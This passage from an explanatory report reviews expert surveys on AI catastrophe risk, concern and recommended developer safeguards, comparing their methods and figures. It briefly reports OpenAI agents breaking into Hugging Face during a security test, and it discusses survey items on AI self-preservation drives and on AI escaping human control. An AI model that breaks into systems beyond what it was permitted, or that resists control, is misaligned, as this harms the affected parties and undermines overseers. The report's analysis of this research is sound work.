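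The institute also asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Unlike the disputed question from the first wave, this one asked for a probability, though it was still the probability of a panel vote.

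If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The median superforecaster said 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the experts' 80% chance that it happens by the 50% chance that, if it does, it comes by 2050 gives only about a 40% chance overall, so the date with even odds is later than 2050. The experts' 2050 date is close to the 2047 in the last published AI Impacts forecast, but that survey's definition included physical tasks.

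Panellists also made nearer-term forecasts of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This is the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. At 80% success, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected eight hours by 2028. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was most of the increase the median expert expected by the end of 2026, with more than seven months of the year left.

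In LEAP's survey, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Pew found almost the same share among experts (56%) but only 17% among the public. LEAP's public sample consists largely of people willing to complete long online studies, and weighting by age or income may not make them typical. The gap between the two public results could also come from differences in question wording or from LEAP's later date.

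### Risks and benefits under slow and rapid progress

The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about catastrophes caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Panellists gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. These are the median expert's:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
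| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even with rapid progress, the estimate for 2030 is far below the 21% that Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel gave its highest-rated risks. But the thresholds differ, since ten percent of humanity is more than 800 million people, while the Delphi threshold included a loss of $100 billion.

The ninth wave also allows a closer comparison with the Delphi panel, because it asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Together, these imply about a 16% chance by 2031 for all types of AI risk combined. That is lower than the Delphi panel's estimate for weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though 50 deaths is a much lower bar than a million. Part of the difference may be that LEAP asked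 about a single event, while some Delphi panellists added up losses over five years. The rest suggests that LEAP's broader group of experts is less worried than the Delphi panel's risk specialists.

Superforecasters put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 70%, higher than the experts did. Their low 2022 estimates of extinction risk therefore don't mean they expect AI to be harmless.

The panel's experts see a one-in-ten chance of mass death from rapid AI progress, but they also expect it to save many lives. The tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July, covered AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. The median expert also expects US life expectancy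 in 2100 to be 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress.

These estimates depend on how fast AI develops, so an overall estimate of risk also requires a probability for each scenario. The 23% from the first wave isn't such a probability, because it was a forecast of votes. If the risk under moderate progress is between the risks in the other two scenarios, the median estimates imply an overall chance of between 2% and 10% of an AI catastrophe on this scale by 2100.

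## Why experts' estimates differ so widely

Median forecasts don't show how far apart individual experts are. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites two computer scientists near the ends of the range. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, often called "P(doom)", at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero.

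Experts' estimates differ partly because there are no past cases to judge from. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, panellists disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. But the lack of data doesn't explain why one expert settles on 1% and another on 50%. Perhaps learning the arguments about AI risk makes people more worried, or perhaps people who are already worried are the ones who study the arguments, join the field and answer surveys about it.

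### Knowing the terms

Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 replied, a response rate of about 10%. Most of the people contacted had published at NeurIPS. The rest were mainly PhD students in machine learning, plus some LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship programme. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

The survey asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety:

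| Concept | Meaning | Had never or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to seek certain things, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% | 21% |
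| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% had either never heard of empirical risk minimization or had only heard of it. This is the textbook name for training a model to make as few errors as possible on its data, which is much of what machine-learning researchers do. Similarly, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, an idea close to instrumental convergence.

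Respondents also rated nine statements about AI, and Field found that their answers formed two clusters. The "controllable tool" cluster includes the beliefs that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is generally overstated. The "uncontrollable agent" cluster includes the beliefs that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People with "tool" beliefs tended to want artificial general intelligence sooner.

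These are clusters of answers rather than of people, and many respondents seem to have held beliefs from both. For example, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently hold both views, so the 77% doesn't measure how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. Despite its title, the paper reports no probabilities.

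Lack of familiarity with safety concepts was linked to lower concern in Field's survey, but less closely than Field's phrase "strongly correlated" suggests. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The strongest correlation was −0.30, with the belief that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The correlation with agreement that researchers should be concerned was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

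Even this weak relationship may come mostly from the safety researchers, who numbered at most ten. They use these terms at work, and their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 among academics. A rough calculation suggests that if they rated their familiarity near the top of the scale, they could account for most of the −0.23 even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

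The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could use the same survey to argue that people worry because they don't understand the engineering.

### The people at the summit

Estimates can be much higher in a group that works on these dangers. In February 2026, before that year's Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, equal to the median among AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Unlike the survey's question, though, the summit's didn't mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

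One critic objected that the organisers had chosen people partly for sharing views common in effective altruism and had told them to read memos by prominent members of that group. The critic also objected that the organisers then presented the results as what leaders in AI safety think, and guessed that the invitees represent about 30% of thinking on the subject. The organisers accepted that the guest list was selective, as they would expect for an event on existential risk, but thought the critic overstated the influence of the reading. Attendees' votes soon decided which memos got the most attention, and many people had probably answered before they read any memos or saw the full agenda.

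That is a reasonable reply about the memos, but the invitations matter more for the 25% figure. The disputed memos argued for more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, so they would mainly have affected the answers about priorities, in which 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for that problem. Another commenter pointed out that several groups worried about extinction, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, don't share the views of the group the critic described.

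Selection explains the summit's high estimates better than it explains their wide spread. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the highest was 95%, although most attendees must have known the main arguments. Some of the spread came from the wording. One attendee didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, and another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

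### Inside and outside the companies

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, and nine were at universities. The others worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that faster AI progress would make every other danger worse. This proportion can't be generalized to the whole field, because the interviews were about this subject and the team found many participants through papers and workshops on it.

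Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove, and they were more sceptical that progress would become explosive. This suggests that academics expected automation later, but the paper doesn't compare the two groups' dates. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), an essay on the interviews, reports that 12 of the 21 people who gave a clear answer thought that continuing to scale up present methods would be enough.

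Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and a PhD student who doubted that the language models of the time could produce groundbreaking ideas. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which weakens that doubt, although it is harder to judge whether a research direction is promising than to check a proof.

On governance, participants disagreed most clearly about red lines, which are limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. The paper's text doesn't describe this as a split between companies and universities. One objection was that a limit precise enough to enforce, such as a test score, may have little to do with the danger. A company researcher said verifying compliance would be "a nightmare", and another thought a fixed threshold might ban useful progress. Company staff have an interest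 in avoiding such limits, but a researcher at a non-profit also preferred compulsory reporting and monitoring. Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency.

Participants had several explanations for the divide over automation. People who believe in rapid progress leave universities for AI companies, and company staff have watched their own models exceed expectations. Companies also want to impress investors, while academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". These explanations could all be true, but only the staff's experience with their own models involves knowledge that outsiders lack.

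The four former company researchers offer a partial test because they have seen the companies from inside but no longer work there. Their views on the path to automation were mixed. But four people are too few to support a conclusion, and some may have left because they had doubts. The company employees' joint statement of July 2026 shows that many of them believe automation could be close, but it doesn't show why they believe this.

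### Does knowledge lead to concern, or concern to knowledge?

Suppose that 100 researchers answer a survey, with these results:

| | Know the arguments | Do not know them |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 12 | 16 |
| Not concerned | 8 | 64 |

Of those who know the arguments, 60% are concerned, compared with 20% of the rest. Two different histories could produce exactly these figures. In the first, 20 of the 100 people were concerned at the start, and a compulsory course taught the arguments to a typical group of 20, persuading half of the 16 who weren't already concerned. In the second, 28 were concerned from the start, 12 of them read up on the arguments along with eight curious sceptics, and the reading changed nobody's mind.

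The summit poll, the interviews and most of Field's survey have this problem because they recorded people's views after those people had chosen what to read and where to work. Something else, such as having friends who work on AI safety, could also lead to both knowledge and concern.

Field included a small experiment that avoids the problem. The survey software randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings: three warnings about advanced technology, and a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four readings had similar effects. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large change. It also tested the effect of a few minutes of reading, which is very different from years of study.

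A Harvard event in March 2026 produced a larger shift. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the estimates 89 people gave before and after a talk by Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This suggests that the arguments can raise newcomers' estimates, at least immediately after a talk. But the study had no comparison group, people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and Soares is one of the paper's two authors.

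Before the talk, people who knew more about the subject did not give significantly higher estimates. This is some evidence against the idea that knowledge raises concern, but the audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Newcomers who choose such a talk are probably more worried than most newcomers, which could hide a real difference between newcomers and people who know more.

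The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration is stronger evidence against differences in knowledge being the main explanation. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31, and each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well. But the sceptics' median estimate stayed near 0.1%, and the concerned group's fell only from 25% to 20%. Saeri and colleagues suggest that such exercises might resolve disagreements that their Delphi study could not, but this result gives little reason to expect that.

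The two groups disagreed partly about how to reason. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and started by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct. The groups also disagreed about timing and which outcomes to count. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, their median estimates were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

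Both explanations are probably partly right. Arguments seem to raise concern among some newcomers, and selection raises the average estimates in groups that work on safety. Neither explains why well-informed people still disagree so much.

### What design could separate them

The most direct test would be a larger version of Field's experiment. Researchers would recruit AI scientists without revealing the topic, record their estimates, and randomly assign them to spend several hours reading the best case for concern, the best sceptical case or unrelated material. They would ask everyone for new estimates right after the reading and six months later, including people who didn't finish it. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so a lasting difference between them would have to come from the material. The sceptical group is needed because people may move towards whatever they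 have just read.

Such a study would need about 250 people per group, or 750 in all, to reliably detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. Recruiting them at Field's response rate would take about 7,500 invitations, well under half the number AI Impacts sent in 2023.

Measuring selection requires following the same people over time. Researchers could survey PhD students when they enroll and every year afterward about what they have read, how worried they are and where they plan to work. If students who later join safety groups or frontier companies already differed from their classmates in the first year, selection would explain at least part of the gap. If their views diverged only after they started those jobs, better explanations would be what they learned there, pressure from new colleagues or a financial stake in the company.

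Even a clear result from the experiment would show only that the arguments persuade people, since a persuasive argument can still be wrong.

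## Two expert surveys on which safeguards AI developers should adopt

In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked about "pragmatic" mitigations without naming any. Two older surveys covered specific measures. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asked experts what AI companies should do. In 2024 another team asked experts which measures would reduce particular risks. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either survey, so the available results predate the new models and incidents of 2025 and 2026.

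### Fifty statements in eleven minutes

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied (55%). The survey contained 50 statements, 30 compulsory and 20 optional, about "AGI labs", meaning companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The team also counted Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per answer.

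Respondents rated each statement about what AGI labs should do on a scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) through "neither agree nor disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (2). They could also choose "I don't know", which the team left out of the mean scores but kept in the percentages. On third-party audits, for example, 43 people strongly agreed, seven somewhat agreed and one somewhat disagreed. The mean is therefore (43 × 2 + 7 − 1) ÷ 51, or 1.80, and the agreement share is 50 out of 51, or 98%.

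The share of respondents who agreed averaged 85.2% across the 50 statements, and the mean score averaged 1.39. Only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed any disagreement. The 85.2% average doesn't show how many respondents would have accepted all 50 statements.

Schuett and colleagues draw attention to five practices with 98% support, but seven reached that level. All seven had 50 supporters out of 51:

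| Safeguard | What the developer should do | Strongly agree | The one other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | Identify, analyse and evaluate a powerful model's risks before releasing it | 47 | Neutral |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether the model could help with serious misuse, manipulate people or seek power | 44 | Don't know |
| Third-party model audits | Have an outside body examine a powerful model before release | 43 | Somewhat disagree |
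| Safety restrictions | Limit who can use the model, how they can use it and whether it can reach the internet | 42 | Neutral |
| Red teaming | Pay outside specialists to attack the model and look for failures before release | 42 | Strongly disagree |
| Monitoring | Watch how people use the released model and how it affects society | 40 | Somewhat disagree |
| Review before publication | Check whether research could cause harm before publishing it | 38 | Strongly disagree |

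Several other safeguards had nearly as much support. Forty-nine people agreed that developers should report accidents and near misses to governments and other developers, and 49 wanted developers to have a rehearsed emergency plan, which might include switching a system off. Forty-seven agreed that developers should pause work on a model if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities".

### Where support was weaker

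Only one statement failed to win a majority. These five had the lowest mean scores, and four of them were optional, which is why fewer people answered:

| Developers should... | Agree | Disagree | Neutral or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify other developers before releasing a powerful model | 16 of 38 (42%) | 13% | 45% |
| Not release models much more capable than any existing ones | 21 of 37 (57%) | 16% | 27% |
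| Let rival developers' researchers examine a model before release | 23 of 39 (59%) | 15% | 26% |
| Notify people whom a model will harm before releasing it | 20 of 36 (56%) | 6% | 39% |
| Notify a government body before releasing a powerful model | 37 of 51 (73%) | 10% | 18% |

Even the least popular safeguard had three times as many supporters as opponents. Most of the experts who didn't express support answered "neither" or "don't know", so they were more often unsure than opposed.

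Four of the five would have a developer notify someone outside the company, or give them access, before a release. Audits and red teaming also involve outsiders, but the developer commissions them and presumably has some say over the terms. This may be part of why they were more popular, but it can't be the only reason, since nearly everyone supported reporting accidents to governments and competitors. The fifth statement, on sudden jumps in capability, would have required a company not to release a model much better than existing ones, and it drew the most disagreement of all 50.

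Some low scores came from the wording. A quarter of respondents answered "don't know" on enterprise risk management, which means managing all of an organisation's risks within one framework. Agreement was 57%, or 76% without the "don't know" answers. Schuett and colleagues accept that they should have explained the term. They also think people may have hesitated over registering large training runs with "an appropriate state actor" because the statement didn't specify which body.

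### Company staff and everyone else

Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at AGI labs, 13 at universities and 13 at think tanks or other non-profits, with some people counted in more than one group. None worked in government. Lab staff had the highest average agreement (1.54), followed by civil society (1.36) and academics (1.16). The team suggests that people closer to the technology endorse safeguards more strongly.

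That conclusion looks shaky. Averaging the scores for the 50 statements in the team's own tables gives 1.42 for company staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society, so the lead disappears, and nothing in the published method explains the difference. The statistical test also made the result look more certain than it was, because it treated all the ratings as independent. Someone who likes one safeguard will usually like others, so 25 people giving about 45 ratings each provide much less information than 1,100 separate people would.

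The individual statements are more interesting than the averages. These were some of the largest gaps in mean score:

| Developers should... | Company staff | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| Notify a government body before release | 0.55 | 1.23 |
| Register large training runs with a government body | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Let rival developers' researchers examine models | 1.22 | 0.25 |
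| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.38 | 0.90 |

Company staff were less supportive of pausing and of telling the government, and more supportive of letting other researchers examine their models. This is roughly what their interests would suggest, but none of the differences was statistically significant after the team allowed for testing 50 statements on such small groups. With that many comparisons, two or three differences would pass the usual significance test by chance.

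### How much weight 50 out of 51 can bear

If 50 of 51 randomly chosen people agree with a statement, the 95% confidence interval for agreement in the group they come from runs from about 90% to just under 100%, which would be overwhelming support. However, the interval accounts only for chance in who was picked, not for the views of the 41 invited experts who did not reply.

If all 41 people who did not respond had disagreed, support among the 92 invited would be 54% (50 of 92) for third-party audits, 51% for the pause, and 40% for notifying a government before release. This worst case is very unlikely, since people ignore surveys for many reasons unrelated to their opinions. Audits would pass the common 70% threshold for consensus if as few as 15 of the 41 supported them, so the consensus on the top safeguards is fairly secure among the people invited.

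The team's choice of whom to invite matters more. Schuett and colleagues chose organisations first and then people within them, partly based on who was available and willing to take part. They acknowledge that the list probably favoured experts they already knew. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic, one at GovAI itself, and none at OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta. Another 18 stayed anonymous, so the full group may have been more balanced.

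The team replies that the field was small in 2023 and that 92 people made up a large part of its leading experts. This is a reasonable defence of the sample size, but it is less convincing on the range of expertise. The team itself recommends that future surveys include safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Unlike most AI specialists, these people know what happens to an inspection regime after twenty years.

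The Unjournal (2025), which commissions public reviews of research, had two evaluators assess the survey. Both rated it highly, but the first thought people already committed to safety might be overrepresented. The second, whose review involved a minor conflict of interest, raised a concern about the choice of statements. The GovAI team had taken many of them from what companies were already doing or planning to do, then asked a group that was about half company staff whether companies should do them.

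### Which measures would reduce which risks

In the 2024 survey, 76 respondents judged how well each of 27 measures for general-purpose AI would work against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. The organisers looked for people with influential publications, leading roles in professional bodies or a record at major AI conferences, and tried to include a range of countries and institutions.

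Three measures stood out. The range for each covers the different kinds of risk:

| Measure | Share agreeing that it is effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Pre-deployment risk assessments | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% |

The order of the three means little, because even if all 76 people rated every measure, a result of 70% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The figures are also shares of people who think a measure works, not estimates of how much it works. If 87% of experts believe that audits would cut a risk, the figure is 87% whether they expect audits to cut it by a twentieth or by half.

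These measures probably did well partly because they aren't specific to one type of harm. A filter that blocks questions about viruses does nothing about biased hiring software, but an auditor can look for both. Incident reporting also helps developers who had no part in the original failure, because they can check their own models for the same fault. Reports need detail to be useful, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to describe the chain of events, the model's part in it, the harm and the root cause. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The institute is a non-profit that works on risks from AI and grades companies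 on safety.

Respondents also judged whether each measure was technically feasible, and at least 91% said yes for each of the 27. Such uniform answers are little help in choosing between measures. Technical feasibility also excludes most of what makes safeguards difficult in practice, such as cost, trade secrets and a shortage of qualified auditors.

The question about preferred combinations, in which experts picked the set of measures they would use together, may be the most informative part. Rating measures one at a time hides duplication. An expert might think that a company's own risk assessment and an outside audit are both effective, but see little need for the audit if the assessment is thorough. The same three measures ranked highest, each appearing in more than 40% of the combinations, which makes it less likely that they had scored well only because they are familiar and hard to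 object to. But 40% is well below 62%, the lowest agreement share for any of the three, so some experts left out measures they had called effective.

Both surveys covered third-party audits before release, which allows a rough comparison. In 2023, 98% of respondents said developers should commission them. In 2024, between 62% and 87% thought they would be effective, depending on the risk. The surveys had different respondents, so the different questions may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that a fair number of the 98% support audits on principle or as a precaution, without being confident that they work.

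### Agreement in principle

Neither survey asked respondents to weigh trade-offs. The first evaluator asks, in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, whether respondents would still support red teaming or outside audits "if they significantly delayed product releases". The GovAI statements don't mention delays, costs or competitors.

On 5 May 2023, three days before the survey closed, 21 of the invited experts attended an online workshop with the survey team and listed obstacles to good practice. One was competition between companies, which Saeri and colleagues also describe. Companies that cooperated instead could break competition law, and a developer's written record of a risk might become evidence in court. Any of these obstacles could lead someone who strongly agrees with a safeguard to delay adopting it. The survey cannot show how often this would happen,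 because respondents rated their agreement on a five-point scale without having to weigh the drawbacks.

The statement on pausing is the clearest case. It did not specify which capabilities are dangerous enough, who decides, how long the pause should last or whether it applies if competitors carry on. Someone could have agreed with it in 2023 and opposed every proposal for a pause since without changing their mind. Companies have found a commitment to pause hard to keep. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier promises to pause.

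Experts who agree that AI developers should be audited may also have different kinds of audit in mind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". It sets out four levels of assurance, from an examination of a system over a limited time to continuous checking that would work even if someone were trying to deceive the auditor. The GovAI statement would cover all four. Suppose that, of the 50 people who agreed with it, 20 pictured a two-week test, 20 a long inspection with access to internal documents, and ten permanent outside checking, and that each would accept the version they pictured or anything lighter. The two-week test would then have 50 supporters, the inspection 30, and permanent checking only ten.

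The outside testing that companies had arranged by 2025 was closer to the light end. The longest continuous access any outside tester had to OpenAI's GPT-5 before release was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The testers included American and British government institutes, and some could use versions with the safety filters off or without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. That is serious access to the model, but not an examination of the company. More developers had begun testing by the end of that year, though reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still found that the tests covered a narrow range of risks and had weak validity, and that the external reviewers were not truly independent. A company that arranged this kind of testing could still truthfully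 say that it does what 98% of the experts recommended.

Schuett and colleagues anticipated the complaint about vague statements. They suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, but call this "a feature, not a bug", because a survey can identify which ideas have broad support and others can then work out the details. That is a fair purpose for a first survey, but the details remain to be agreed, and experts may well agree less about them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* describes a public consultation on the points at which a developer should have to take extra precautions. Participants mostly agreed that several parties should set these thresholds and that there should be more than one type. They were divided over exactly how to set them, how many there should be and what role the amount of computing power used in training should play.

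The GovAI team also acknowledged that it had not specified dates in its statements, so one respondent may have thought developers should start at once and another only as they approach artificial general intelligence. That difference matters more now, three years later, because models are far more capable than those of 2023.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 review, separates problems on which there is no scientific or technical consensus from shortcomings in implementation "despite apparent consensus". Outside testing before release seems to belong partly to both categories, since hardly anyone objects to it but experts have not yet agreed on what makes a good test.

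### "Should" and "must"

Neither result shows that experts favor legislation, since a person can believe that companies should publish their safety plans and also that a law requiring it would be slow, badly drafted or out of date within a year. Schuett and colleagues describe a path on which companies try out practices, the best become accepted, standards bodies write them down and legislators eventually turn them into law. They say their survey mainly supports the second step. They also tell regulators to use the findings when deciding what to require, which calls for stronger evidence.

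Support may be weaker for some safeguards that involve governments. While 84% of respondents strongly agreed with third-party audits, 37% strongly agreed that developers should register large training runs with a government body, and 25% that they should notify one before a release. But 76% strongly agreed with reporting accidents, so these experts did not oppose all state involvement. Several people at the workshop wanted outside pressure on companies, including binding regulation. Some governments have introduced binding rules, including China, which now requires incident reporting.

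Wording alone can greatly change support for a legal safeguard, at least among the public. In a 2026 poll of American voters, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports support for government oversight of AI ranging from 59% to 78%, depending on how the question described it. The lowest figure was for national-security testing of the most capable models, one of the more concrete versions. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and voters are not experts, so these percentages can't be applied to experts. Researchers could inexpensively test the effect of wording on experts by describing the same audit to random groups with no stated downside, with a month's delay, or as a legal duty backed by fines, and measuring how much of the 98% support remains.

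## Surveys of national security and foreign policy practitioners

None of the respondents to GovAI's 2023 survey worked in government, so it can't show what officials think of the safeguards it listed. In 2026, two American think tanks surveyed people closer to government. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed national security practitioners, and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed foreign policy experts. A few smaller or older surveys cover legislators, local officials and civil servants.

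### Who answered the IST survey

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports IST's survey of 111 people, conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026. IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and referrals from earlier respondents, and offered each respondent $150 to answer over 70 questions.

Serving and former US government staff made up 87% of the respondents. The rest were academics, technologists and private-sector experts. The published results don't separate serving officials from former ones. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Bridget Williams, one of the survey's authors, as saying that many were still in government, but gives no number. The distinction matters because someone who left when the administration changed may disagree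 with the new administration's policies more than someone who stayed. Of those with government experience, 47% had worked at the Department of Defense, 36% at the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President. Their median time in government was ten years.

About 93% of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the survey covers the part of the national security establishment already interested in AI. IST's chief executive and a retired general write in the foreword that the sample size was meant to keep the group from leaning too far in either direction. Sample size can't prevent that, because even a thousand people recruited through the same networks would probably lean the same way.

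The Future of Life Institute paid for the survey and was a partner in the project. It has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has a policy that funders do not determine its conclusions, and staff of the Forecasting Research Institute helped with the questions and analysis. A sponsor can also affect who replies. Before anyone had answered a question, the project's public page, IST's *AI Risk Barometer*, opened with the claim that "AI is advancing faster than our ability to govern it". An official who disagreed may have been less willing to spend 40 minutes on the survey.

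The survey's timing probably lowered the estimates. IST closed it six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. Tkeshelashvili expects that this and similar incidents would have changed the answers.

### Loss of control and tolerance for catastrophe

IST asked respondents for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, so respondents agreed little on the size of the risk.

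The 33% is a median, meaning that half of the respondents put the chance at 33% or higher. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreported this as "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", as if a third of the respondents had predicted it. According to Mauro, Tkeshelashvili went further at the launch event and called respondents "very confident" that AI would escape human control, which doesn't fit a median of 33%.

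It is also unclear what respondents counted as losing control. The full report describes AI operating outside human control, while the press release adds that there is no way to regain it. An agent that escapes from a test and is brought back under control after a weekend would meet only the first description.

Forty percent of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050, and 26% saw at least a 10% chance. Someone who put the chance of loss of control at 33% and of catastrophe at 4% must think that at most one in eight such losses of control would kill that many people. Most respondents put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

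These estimates are well below the 21% average that Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel gave for a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 alone. The gap is consistent with the suspicion that many Delphi panellists were thinking of financial losses rather than deaths, though the two groups also differ in other ways.

For its most quoted result, IST asked how likely such a catastrophe would have to be before pursuing AI leadership became unacceptable. The answers varied enormously. About 35% of respondents drew the line below 1%, while 12% drew it at 20% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name a figure. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then compared each person's limit with the same person's estimate of the risk. The percentages are theirs, and the numbers of people follow from them:

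| Estimated risk compared with own limit | People | Share of the 56 who gave both |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% |

The first two rows add up to the 61% who put the risk "at or above" their limit. They are a majority of those who answered both questions, but only 34 of the survey's 111 respondents. A heading in the report's appendix overstates the result by placing "most experts" above their own threshold, since only 45% put the risk above it. The nine people in the middle row could be on either side of their limit, because they chose from ranges.

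The two questions also cover different risks. The estimate includes a catastrophe caused by anyone's AI, for example if a terrorist used a Chinese model, while the limit concerns the risk accepted in order to pursue AI leadership. Respondents worried most about misuse by adversaries, which 72% ranked among the top three AI threats to US security, compared with 39% for people gradually ceding decisions to AI. A respondent could find the total risk intolerable and still believe that American leadership reduces it.

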